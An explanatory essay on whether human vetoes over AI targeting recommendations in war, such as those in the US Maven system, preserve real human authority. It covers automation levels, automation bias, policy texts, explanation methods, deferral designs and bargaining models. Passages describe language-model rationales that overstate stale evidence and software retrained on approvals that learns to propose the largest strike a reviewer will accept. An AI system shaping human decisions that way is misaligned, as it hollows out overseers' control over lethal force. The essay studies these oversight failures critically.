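# Human veto over explainable machine recommendations in armed conflict

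## What it means to give a person a veto

Armed forces use machine-learning software to search surveillance data for possible targets and to propose what to do about them. In some of these systems, the software cannot act on its own proposal. A person reads the proposal, usually with some explanation of it, and can reject it. Governments rely on this veto when they promise that people will stay in charge of the use of force, so it matters how much of the decision the veto leaves to people.

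A system might compare drone footage, phone signals and old strike reports, then recommend that an officer target a two-storey building on the edge of a town. It lists its reasons: vehicles of a type that a militia uses have parked there, a phone linked to a known commander was inside last night, and foot traffic has risen since Monday. Its confidence score is 87 per cent. The officer can approve or reject the recommendation. She knows that the town's clinic moved to that street after a flood, which would also explain the foot traffic, but the list does not mention the clinic.

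The building example is invented, but the US military divides the work in much the same way with its Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to pick out objects in drone video. In an April 2026 paper on AI in warfare, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote, "The algorithm surfaces targets, and humans decide what to do with them."

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action to a person, who makes the decision. A veto is the person's rejection of a recommended action, which stops it from going ahead. An override is any departure from a recommendation, including a veto. If the system recommends a strike on a building, an officer can override it by vetoing the strike, moving it to an hour when the street is empty, or ordering a strike on a building that the software never proposed.

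The clinic example shows why anyone would want a person involved. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018), which the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored, classifies what a human and a machine know between them. It uses the term "unknown knowns" for things outside the model's scope that the person deciding knows. A veto can improve on the machine alone in these cases, and an explanation may help by showing the person what the model has left out. If neither the model nor the person knows about the clinic, a veto will not protect it.

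### Consent, exception and the scale of automation

A designer who gives a person a veto must decide what happens when that person does nothing. The system can wait until the person agrees (approval by consent) or go ahead unless the person stops it in time (approval by exception).

Both designs fall on a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The commonly used wording comes from a 2000 paper by Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, and is roughly as follows.

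| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes the whole decision and acts on it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Decides whether to take it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approval by consent |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation after a limited time for a veto | Approval by exception |
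| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and selects what to report | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | None |

The officer in the example works at level 4 if her approval only starts a chain of human orders, and at level 5 if it releases the weapon. A small software change would move her to level 6: a countdown after which the weapon fires unless she has rejected the strike. She would see the same building and the same reasons, but a dropped radio link, a second alarm or a moment's inattention would now lead to a strike, whereas at level 5 no strike would follow. Requiring consent is not safer everywhere, however. The argument for approval by exception is strongest in air defence, where failing to respond to an incoming missile can get people killed.

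A single level rarely describes a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommended rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The officer may hold a level 5 veto over the strike while the software alone chooses which of several thousand buildings to show her, and her veto does not cover the buildings it leaves out.

Military writers more often speak of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, defines the three usual phrases. With a human "in the loop", a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", operators can monitor the weapon and halt an engagement. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. The first two phrases correspond loosely to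 consent and exception, but they describe weapons and fit awkwardly on software that only advises. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that people routinely conflate the key terms in this field.

### Trusting the machine too much and too little

A person with a veto can err by approving a recommendation they should have rejected (a missed veto) or by rejecting one they should have approved (a wrongful veto).

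Missed vetoes often come from automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, in severe cases despite contradictory evidence. They distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect directions from the machine, as the officer would if she set aside what she knew about the clinic because the score was 87 per cent. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. They illustrate extreme deference with a case that did not involve AI, in which the UK Post Office pursued 736 sub-postmasters based on a faulty accounting system because its managers found mass theft easier to believe than a software error.

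Omission errors are the harder of the two for a veto to deal with. If the software raises no alarm about an approaching aircraft, there is no recommendation to reject, and only the broader power to override helps. A design that lets the operator approve or reject recommendations but not start an action herself does not cover omission errors.

Wrongful vetoes can come from algorithm aversion, the rejection of sound machine advice out of distrust of the machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even though it forecast better than a human. In war, such distrust can harm people, such as the crew of a ship whose commander dismisses a correct missile warning. Kahn and colleagues include one military case, involving the US Navy's Aegis combat system, in which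 they judge that bias against the automation caused the harm.

An officer with a veto can err by accepting bad recommendations or by rejecting good ones, and the obvious remedy for each error makes the other worse. Officers who are repeatedly told that the software makes mistakes will reject more of its bad recommendations, and probably more of its good ones. A commander should want an officer who can tell good recommendations from bad ones, but cannot judge that ability from the number of rejections alone.

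### Formal and effective authority

Suppose the system recommends 100 strikes and 10 of them are wrong. An officer who approves everything lets all 10 through. A careful officer vetoes 12 strikes, of which 8 are wrong and 4 are right. A colleague who is short of time and wants to look careful also vetoes 12, but picks them at random, so on average he stops about 1 wrong strike and 11 right ones. The careful officer and her colleague have the same override rate, the share of recommendations that a person overrides, of 12 per cent.

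All three hold the same formal authority, meaning the right under the rules to make the final decision. They differ in effective authority, which is how much a person's judgement changes what is done. The officer who approves everything has none, because the same buildings would be attacked without her. The random vetoes do change what happens, but they aren't effective authority either, because they involve no judgement about the targets. The formal models give more than one way to measure effective authority.

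A person can lose effective authority without any change to the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that automation bias, short decision windows and the speed of machines turn nominal supervision into "rubber-stamping". They want Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. The group is campaigning for a law and only asserts that oversight "collapses" under realistic conditions; later sections cover experiments and wartime records that bear on this claim. At an ordinary reading speed, five seconds is enough for about twenty words, so an officer could read one or two of the system's reasons but would have no time to check them. The proposal would therefore guarantee a formal chance to object but leave little room for judgement.

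### What the written rules require

The most detailed public rule is the US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and, as far as the public record shows, last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, adds in its summary of the 2023 text that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

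The US government deliberately gives "appropriate" no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government white paper that calls it "a flexible term", since the right level of judgement may vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. The Service also points out that human judgement here means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. This flexibility has some merit, because an air-defence crew has little in common with a planner who has two days to study a building. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the last revision as a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities that dated from 2012.

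The directive has a larger gap for decision support. It does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to exclude software that nominates a building but fires nothing. The missile fired at that building is still covered, but it easily qualifies as semi-autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon is one that engages only targets "selected by a human operator". An officer meets that definition by approving the software's nomination, whether the decision takes two seconds or a whole morning.

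The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect servicemembers and allies if the revision limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote in his separate assessment in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that an update was already expected and made sense, though everything depended on its substance. Tan described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 wording remains the latest that anyone can quote with confidence.

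The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, that definition could cover a level 7 system, which acts first and informs the person afterwards.

Allied policies differ more in wording than in substance. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, compares several, including British policy, which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO's principles, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In November 2023 the US State Department published a political declaration on how armed forces should use AI and autonomy responsibly, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. The declaration is broader because it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It also calls on states to train the people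 who use or approve military AI so as to reduce automation bias, but it is not binding and sets no test of whether the training has worked.

A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting what diplomats call the rolling text. Its 2025 versions call for context-appropriate human judgement and control over lethal autonomous weapons, which they describe as able to identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A system that waits for an officer's approval therefore falls largely outside the draft, even if that approval is only a formality.

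The commitments on nuclear weapons are shorter and firmer. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved a similar rule in its draft of the annual defence bill, which would ban the use of AI for any decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft did not take up a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. A president could therefore comply with both texts by making the launch decision personally, even if software had prepared the list of targets and the threat assessment behind it.

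Almost all of these provisions specify who has the right to decide, and a few cover the conditions for deciding well. Directive 3000.09 requires training, an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", and tests of the weapon in realistic conditions. None of the published requirements described here calls for measuring how often operators catch a wrong recommendation, although a tester could do this by planting known errors among good recommendations and counting how many the operators catch.

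The Senate draft would come somewhat closer. It would require methods for human intervention, records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Investigators could at least use these to reconstruct what an operator saw before approving a target. The Pentagon's operational test office would do the testing, but this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

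## How the systems are built

An officer with a veto sees only the last part of the process. By the time a building appears on her screen, other people have chosen the data the software reads, trained a model on that data and set the score a building must reach before anyone looks at it. The value of her veto depends a good deal on those choices.

The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-documented example. Every US combatant command uses it, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026). In March 2026, Pentagon policy still required people to select all targets (Defense One, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, went further in a post that month, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026): "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

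### From source data to strike

The two-storey building from the earlier example enters the system as data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven's version for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has drawn on more since. Its computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts then check the labels. The clinic's move after the flood might appear in a town council notice, but if nobody has connected that kind of document to the system, no later step will bring it in.

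A model then turns the data into a score. Ideally, a score of 87 per cent means that about 87 of every 100 buildings with that score are militia sites. That holds only if the developer has checked the scores against known outcomes, and many have not. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, warns that ordinary training omits this check and that the resulting high scores can lead users to overrate the model.

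The software then applies a threshold or ranking to its scores. Suppose it scores 5,000 buildings and a cut-off of 80 leaves 60 on the officer's list. Lowering the cut-off to 70 might leave 200. She could still reject any of them, but she would have the same number of hours to review more than three times as many buildings. According to press accounts, the Israeli system Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as targets. The people who set such limits need not be the people who review the results. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how, on US ships with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew prepares packages of automated behaviour before each deployment, and the captain activates them.

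The recommendation now reaches the review screen with its explanation. In Maven, the user can then open a ranked list of recommended aircraft or other weapons for the strike and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can also order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects. Before Maven, staff moved this information between eight or nine systems by hand, which was slow but meant more people handled each target. *Apps for Decision Advantage* (2024), a set of DoD slides, reports that workflow software cut the time to nominate and approve a dynamic target (one that forces find during an operation) from days to hours.

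How much is lost in a veto depends on what the software does next. *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), a study of teams handling a simulated emergency, includes an accept-or-reject design for comparison. Five AI agents write one complete plan, and the incident commander accepts or rejects it. If the commander rejects it, the agents start over. A commander who dislikes one detail must therefore accept that detail or lose the whole plan, which is a strong reason not to use the veto.

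Last, the system logs what happened. The Pentagon slides list tracked changes as an improvement, because staff previously often could not tell who had altered a target or why. Feldman and colleagues want every military model to record which inputs led to which recommendation, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident and developers can retrain the model. Retraining is risky, however, if the log omits how the officer reached her decision. If she rejects the building because of the clinic and the log stores only "rejected", training on that entry teaches the model to give less weight to militia vehicles and a commander's phone. Similarly, an approval she gave without looking enters the training data as a confirmed target.

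The table shows her position at each step of a typical system with approval by consent, and where approval by exception would differ.

| Step | What she can change | What she cannot change | If she does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Can ask for another drone pass or a newer report | Which feeds the system reads | Collection continues |
| Model score | Can correct a wrong label on an image | The model's weights | The score stands |
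| Threshold or ranking | Her own filters and sort order | The cut-off that others set | Buildings below it stay hidden |
| Explanation | Can open more detail, if there is any | Which reasons the software lists | The recommendation stays as it is |
| Review screen | Notes, and the order in which she reads | The choices on offer | The case waits, expires or passes to a colleague |
| Veto point | Approves, rejects or sometimes amends | The default that follows silence | Consent: no strike. Exception: the strike goes ahead |
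| Action | Can call it off while recall is possible | Anything after impact | An approved strike continues |
| Log | Her stated reason, if there is a field for it | How developers use the entry | The entry may be blank, or may count as agreement |

### What the explanation shows

A second invented example is a warehouse. The software awards points for three features, adds them up and shows the officer any building that reaches 60. The warehouse gets 15 points for militia-type vehicles outside this week, 10 for a known phone inside last night and 45 for a six-year-old intelligence record that lists it as a weapons store. Its total is 70, so the software shows it to the officer, although a furniture company has bought the building since the record was made.

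If the officer sees this sum, she has an interpretable scorecard. She can follow the entire calculation, notice that the record supplies 45 of the 70 points, cross it out and arrive at 25, well below the cut-off. But somebody has to build a model simple enough to write on a card, and no such model can find a vehicle in drone video.

For more complicated models, developers often use feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs. The most common method rests on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a coalition among its members. With a set $N$ of $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

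$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average score when the software fixes the features in $S$ at this building's values and lets the others vary as they do across all buildings. The bracket is the change in that average when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average change over every order in which the features could join.

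Suppose 20 per cent of all buildings have the vehicles, 10 per cent have the phone and 20 per cent have such a record. The average building then scores 3 + 1 + 9 = 13 points.

| Feature | Points for the warehouse | Average points | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles this week | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Phone last night | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Intelligence record | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| Total | 70 | 13 | 57 |

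The Shapley values add up to 57, the gap between the warehouse and an average building. In a plain sum, each feature makes the same difference whichever group it joins, so the values are easier to read than when features interact. Suppose a different model adds 30 points only if the vehicles and the phone appear together. If the baseline is a building with neither, the formula assigns 15 points to each, but the score drops by all 30 if the phone report turns out to be false. An officer who read "phone: 15" as the phone's full effect would underestimate how much the score depended on it. The calculation also grows quickly. Three features form 8 groups and thirty form more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

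Attribution would show the officer that the record mattered most, but not that it was six years old. For that she needs the source data, such as the record itself, with its date, or the drone image inside Maven's yellow box. Attribution and source data work better together, because source data alone might include the old record third in a list of documents, with nothing to show that the recommendation depended on it.

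A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. The warehouse would have scored 25 without the record and 55 without the vehicles, and either score would have been too low for the officer to see it. Software that looks for the smallest sufficient change would show her the explanation about the vehicles. She might then spend her time checking the vehicles, find that they are real and approve the strike.

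A language model can write the reasons as prose: "Recent vehicle movements and a commander's phone are consistent with the site's established role as a weapons store." Every part of this invented example has some basis in the data, but "established" presents a six-year-old entry as current fact. Maven already includes a language-model layer. A former technology chief of the project, cited by CSIS, said such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. Punzi and colleagues caution that language models can produce false but persuasive text with undue confidence, though the main clinical trial they discuss used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A written rationale also may not describe how the score was calculated, especially if one model calculates the score and another writes the rationale.

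### Which cases reach a person

The simplest arrangement sends every recommendation to a person who can veto any of them, but reviewing them all takes time. According to an analysis reported in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the ultimate goal for Maven is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One reviewer would have 3.6 seconds per decision. A team of 20 splitting the work evenly would have 72 seconds per decision, enough to read an explanation and perhaps open one source document. Not all of these decisions would be strikes, but their volume explains why engineers look for ways to send people fewer cases.

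One design has the machine hand over to a person the cases it is likely to get wrong. The oldest form of this design, learning to reject, assigns a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer and a fixed penalty $R$ to each case handed over. The expected penalty is lowest when the machine hands over every case in which its chance of error exceeds $R$. If $R$ is 0.1, the machine classifies a building itself when its chance of error is 5 per cent and hands the building over when that chance is 15 per cent.

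Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how well the person would do. Developers train the system to keep the total of this quantity low over all cases $x$:

$$L(x)=(1-r(x))\,L_M(x)+r(x)\,L_H(x)$$

The rule $r(x)$ equals 1 if the person decides and 0 if the machine does, while $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the losses from the machine's errors and the person's. Suppose the machine misjudges 20 per cent of buildings photographed through cloud and officers misjudge 30 per cent. The machine should decide those cases despite its uncertainty. If it misjudges 6 per cent of buildings near the market, where officers who know the town misjudge only 2 per cent, the officers should decide even though the machine is fairly confident.

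This is an attractive use of scarce attention, but it removes the human veto over every decision the machine keeps. Punzi, Setzu and colleagues, in *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, point out that such designs expect the expert to "blindly accept" those decisions. The clinic would be at particular risk, because the software was 87 per cent confident about that building, and a system that handed over only doubtful cases might never have shown it to the officer. The formula also assumes that a person who receives a case will decide it, so an engineer has to add a rule for when that person doesn't respond.

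Training data are a further obstacle, because learning to defer normally needs both the correct answer and a person's answer for every training case, preferably from the person who will use the system. A hospital may learn from a biopsy whether a mole was cancerous, but an army often cannot establish what was inside a building, especially after destroying it. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a training method that needs far fewer expert answers and reaches similar accuracy on ten public datasets. But its experts were simulated, and unlike any targeting officer, each was always right about one category and guessed about the rest.

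Two terms used for these systems can mislead a military reader. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a "human in the loop" does the task in place of the machine, and a "human on the loop" reviews the machine's answer, typically when its confidence is low. In the US weapons definitions, a human in the loop selects the targets, and a human on the loop can halt an engagement. A contractor could therefore promise a human on the loop and supply someone who reviews the machine's answers, when the officer expected someone who can halt an engagement.

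Sceptical learning reverses the order of work. The officer judges the building first, the model judges it separately, and if they disagree the software may ask whether she wants to change her answer. It does so when this quantity passes a set threshold:

$$\text{scepticism}=c_M\,a_M-c_H\,a_H$$

The model's confidence in its own answer is $c_M$, and its confidence in the officer's is $c_H$. The model's track record, $a_M$, is how often the final decision confirmed that answer in past cases where the model gave it. The officer's track record, $a_H$, is the same measure for her answer. Suppose she marks a building as civilian, while the model puts 80 per cent on military and 20 per cent on civilian. With track records of 0.90 for the model and 0.95 for her, the result is (0.80 × 0.90) − (0.20 × 0.95) = 0.53. This exceeds 0.05, the threshold one of the studies below used, so the software would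 query her. Her answer stands unless she accepts the suggestion.

She therefore forms a view before any machine advice can sway her, which the other arrangements do not guarantee. However, she has to spend the full time on every case, and the track records measure agreement with her final decisions rather than with the truth. If she consistently mistakes clinics for barracks, she will train the model to agree with her.

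### BRIDGET and FRANK

Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024), in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, propose BRIDGET, a system that moves between these arrangements. It starts in a human-in-command phase, in which the user holds a full veto. This phase is sceptical learning with two additions: recent cases count for more than old ones in the track records, and the user can ask for an explanation of any suggestion. The software can move to the machine-in-command phase only after it has processed a minimum number of cases, the model's recent record has passed a threshold and the user has agreed to the change.

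From then on the machine labels the cases. It multiplies its confidence by its recent track record to get its "belief", and calls the user back if this falls below a limit $\beta$. It also calls her back on a random selection of cases above the limit, to guard against over-reliance. In Mazzoni and colleagues' simple version, with a limit of 0.8, the machine calls her back on about one in five of the cases above it. If it calls her back too often for low belief, or its record declines, it notifies her and she can resume command.

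The random checks are the most useful part of the design for catching confident mistakes, because only they could bring the clinic to a person's attention in this phase. But $\beta$ sets both the confidence limit and the rate of random checks. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 sends the user more doubtful cases but cuts the random checks from one in five to one in twenty. A cautious commander who raised it would get less protection against confident errors, so a military version would need two separate settings. The user has no veto over cases that the software does not send back.

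The 2024 paper contains no tests. A University of Pisa master's thesis, *BRIDGET* (2026), implemented the system and tested it on standard benchmark datasets with synthetic experts in place of people.

FRANK, a related system, keeps the human-led arrangement and adds a supervisor. As described in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* (Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia, 2025), it checks each of the user's decisions. If a rule written by the supervisor covers the case, the rule decides it, even if the user disagrees. If the case matches an earlier one in everything except a protected attribute such as sex, the user must either give it the same label or change the earlier one. The model makes a sceptical suggestion only if neither check applies, and the user can refuse it. The software also periodically proposes changes to past decisions to reduce differences between groups,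 which the user can refuse too. The user's "full veto power" covers the model's suggestions but not the supervisor's rules.

The tests used public data on income, reoffending and job promotion, with 2,000 cases from each and five kinds of simulated user. On the promotion data, the other checks raised a careless user's accuracy from 75 to 83 per cent, even though that user refused every suggestion from the model. A perfect user's accuracy fell from 100 to 91 per cent. On the reoffending data, a single supervisor rule that assigned one label to everybody with a prior offence cut the perfect user's accuracy from 100 to 65 per cent. A commander's binding rule, such as "any building with a weapons record is a military site", could likewise reduce the accuracy of an officer who knew about the furniture company.

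FRANK can also show examples and counterexamples to support a suggestion. One type of simulated user was programmed to accept any suggestion for which it agreed with more than half of the examples and counterexamples. It accepted 94 per cent of suggestions on the reoffending data, compared with 50 per cent for a version that chose at random. The final decisions became less discriminatory, but their accuracy fell from 60 to 53 per cent. These results depend on a programmed acceptance rule, so they provide little evidence of how officers would react.

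Neither BRIDGET nor FRANK is a military system. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a military case, in which an operator and an AI agent jointly judge whether the expected civilian harm from a cyberattack on air defences is proportionate to the military gain. In its simulation, the operator and agent both improved over the first 30 minutes, but when conditions became more volatile, trust collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could reduce the machine's autonomy. Here too the operator was represented by equations, but the timing problem would apply to any design that shifts control during a battle, including BRIDGET.

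### The decision sovereignty proposal

All these designs assume that the armed forces control the software. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) start from the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's Claude models, which powered Maven's language layer. They argue that a supplier can shape military decisions without formal authority, for instance by updating or withdrawing a model. They propose treating commercial models as replaceable parts inside a structure that the state owns, which they call decision sovereignty. The state keeps control of which model handles a task, which version runs, what the logs record and who approves the final action.

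They require four properties for human authority. Contestability means that authorised staff can reject or override an output without breaking the workflow. The accept-or-reject design above fails this test. Traceability means that staff can see which model, version, data and rules produced an output, so the officer could find the date on the warehouse record. Escalation means that the system automatically sends ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review. Non-self-execution means that no output can directly trigger a strike or other coercive act.

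The escalation property has the same weakness as learning to defer. Both depend on detecting ambiguous cases, and the software detected no ambiguity about the clinic. A rule based on consequences, such as sending every strike in a residential street to a senior officer, would be more reliable because it does not depend on the model's confidence. Non-self-execution rules out approval by exception for strikes, but a reviewer can satisfy it with one click. A system could have all four properties while its reviewers approved everything they saw.

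Wei and Shu did not test the proposal. They describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental, and they withhold the implementation details as trade secrets, so another team could not readily build the same system and test it on reviewers.

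## What formal models say about the authority a veto leaves

Political scientists and economists worked out how much power a veto gives its holder long before anyone could veto software's recommendations. Their models distinguish the right to refuse from the power to change the outcome, and some quantify that power. Most are about voters, managers or judges, so they need some adapting before they apply to a targeting officer.

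### Who writes the proposal

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes on public spending. In Oregon, for example, a school board proposed a budget and residents could only accept or reject it. If they rejected it, spending fell back to the amount the law allowed without a vote, which grew by 6 per cent a year from a 1916 base. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the board, which they called the agenda setter, wanted to spend as much as possible and knew what the voters would accept.

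An officer's veto over a strike can work the same way. Suppose a militia compound has five buildings and the proposer wants to hit all of them. The officer thinks it right to hit two, and she minds each building too many as much as each building too few. Striking four buildings is therefore as bad to her as striking none, since both are two away from her ideal, and she will accept any proposal up to four. A proposer who knows this proposes four, and she approves. Her power to veto has saved the fifth building, but the result is no better for her than no action, while the proposer ends up one building short of the goal instead of five.

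If the fallback is at $q$, the officer's ideal at $r$ and the proposer's at $p$, with $q$ below $r$ and $r$ below $p$, the proposer offers the smaller of $p$ and $2r-q$. Suppose people in the compound are about to fire rockets at her base, so that doing nothing is as bad for her as a point at −1. She will now accept 5, and the proposer gets its ideal. Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern in budgets, where the setter gains more when the fallback is worse.

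They also showed that voters can be better off if the setter may impose some tax without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". In the compound example, suppose the rules allowed a strike on one building without approval. If the officer rejected the proposal, one building would still be struck, so she would accept at most three. The proposer would offer three, which she prefers to four. This is a poor argument for automatic strikes, because a power to amend the proposal would get her to two. But it does show that widening a veto can leave its holder worse off if she still cannot write the proposal.

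Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Some of that structure carries over to targeting software. A program that ranks strike plans by a proxy, such as expected damage to the militia, proposes whichever plan scores highest and has no strategy towards the officer. But if her screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the program still has a monopoly on proposals and she faces a take-it-or-leave-it choice. The program also doesn't control the fallback, which is no strike.

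The assumption that the proposer knows her limit does not hold. A program that did not know her limit would propose striking all five buildings, she would veto the plan, and there would be no strike, which is no better or worse for her than a strike on four.

Developers can supply the missing knowledge without meaning to. Suppose they retrain the program on past approvals, so that it picks the plan whose value multiplied by its chance of approval is highest. Suppose also that it values each building equally. She has approved 95 per cent of plans with two buildings, 90 per cent with three, 70 per cent with four and 10 per cent with five. The products are 1.9, 2.7, 2.8 and 0.5, so the program picks four buildings, the same offer the agenda setter makes, without any strategic reasoning.

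There are good reasons to build software that anticipates a veto. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) shows that when a person follows only some of an algorithm's advice on a series of linked decisions, even rare departures can make the results arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm's expected performance and existing practice. For example, a plan might send in a drone at low altitude because a second strike will destroy the guns that threaten it. If the officer vetoes the second strike, the plan is a bad one. The paper proposes computing recommendations that allow for such departures. But if the software were optimizing for a goal the officer did not share, a similar calculation would find the largest strike she would tolerate.

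The officer's position can improve if the proposer is unsure what she wants. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that the proposer may then do best to offer a menu that includes everything between the fallback and its own ideal. The officer would choose two buildings from that menu and get what she wanted. The paper also finds that the reviewer gets less choice when her preferences are more likely to match the proposer's.

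Repeated proposals can help either the proposer or the reviewer. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) find some outcomes in which the reviewer's private knowledge of her own preferences largely cancels the proposer's power. In others, the proposer does as well as if it could commit to its offers in advance, because it starts with an offer that only reviewers with little to gain would accept, and a refusal then makes a more demanding offer credible. These models assume a proposer that reasons about the reviewer, so they fit a contractor or a staff officer better than a scoring program, though any designer can offer the reviewer a menu of options.

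A menu of options helps an officer only if it includes the one she wants. A screen that offers strikes on three, four or five buildings gives her a choice, but not the option of striking only two. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which concerns AI advice to managers, argues that a system can acquire "real authority" by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

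### Why an uninformed reviewer approves

The term comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They use it for effective control over decisions, as distinct from formal authority. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate who suggests projects. She learns the merits of the options with probability $E$, at a cost in time and effort, and he learns them with probability $e$. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she is not, she approves his suggestion, because a blind choice of her own could be worse. Her expected payoff is

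$$u_P=EB+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B-g_P(E)$$

where $B$ is the value to her of her favourite project and $g_P(E)$ is the cost of becoming informed. In the simplest version, $\alpha$ is the chance that his favourite is also hers.

Suppose software takes the subordinate's place, always has a proposal ($e=1$), and in 80 per cent of cases proposes what the officer would choose if she were fully informed. If she has time to study half the cases, the software's choice stands in the other half, and 10 per cent of all cases end in a choice she would have rejected had she studied them. If she can study only one case in ten, the software's choice stands in 90 per cent of cases and the share she would have rejected rises to 18 per cent, although her formal authority is the same.

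The model also explains why a sensible officer might check less as the software improves. The benefit of slightly more checking is proportional to $1-\alpha e$, which is 0.2 when the software agrees with her 80 per cent of the time and 0.05, a quarter as much, when it agrees 95 per cent of the time. She is making reasonable use of her time, so this is not automation bias, but it reduces the gains from better software. If agreement rises from 80 to 90 per cent and she responds by studying one case in ten instead of half of them, bad outcomes fall only from 10 to 9 per cent, whereas they would have fallen to 5 per cent if she had kept studying half.

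Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that move real authority to the subordinate. They note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury who don't look into the matter until they receive the document usually have to approve it. An officer who first hears of a building when the recommendation appears on her screen is in a similar position.

In Aghion and Tirole's original model, a superior who loses control gets more effort in return, because a subordinate who expects less interference works harder to find good projects. This is part of why they conclude that the best organisations always run with some overload. Leaving software alone does not make it search harder, so an overloaded officer loses control without that benefit, although the analysts who feed the system might work harder, as the model predicts.

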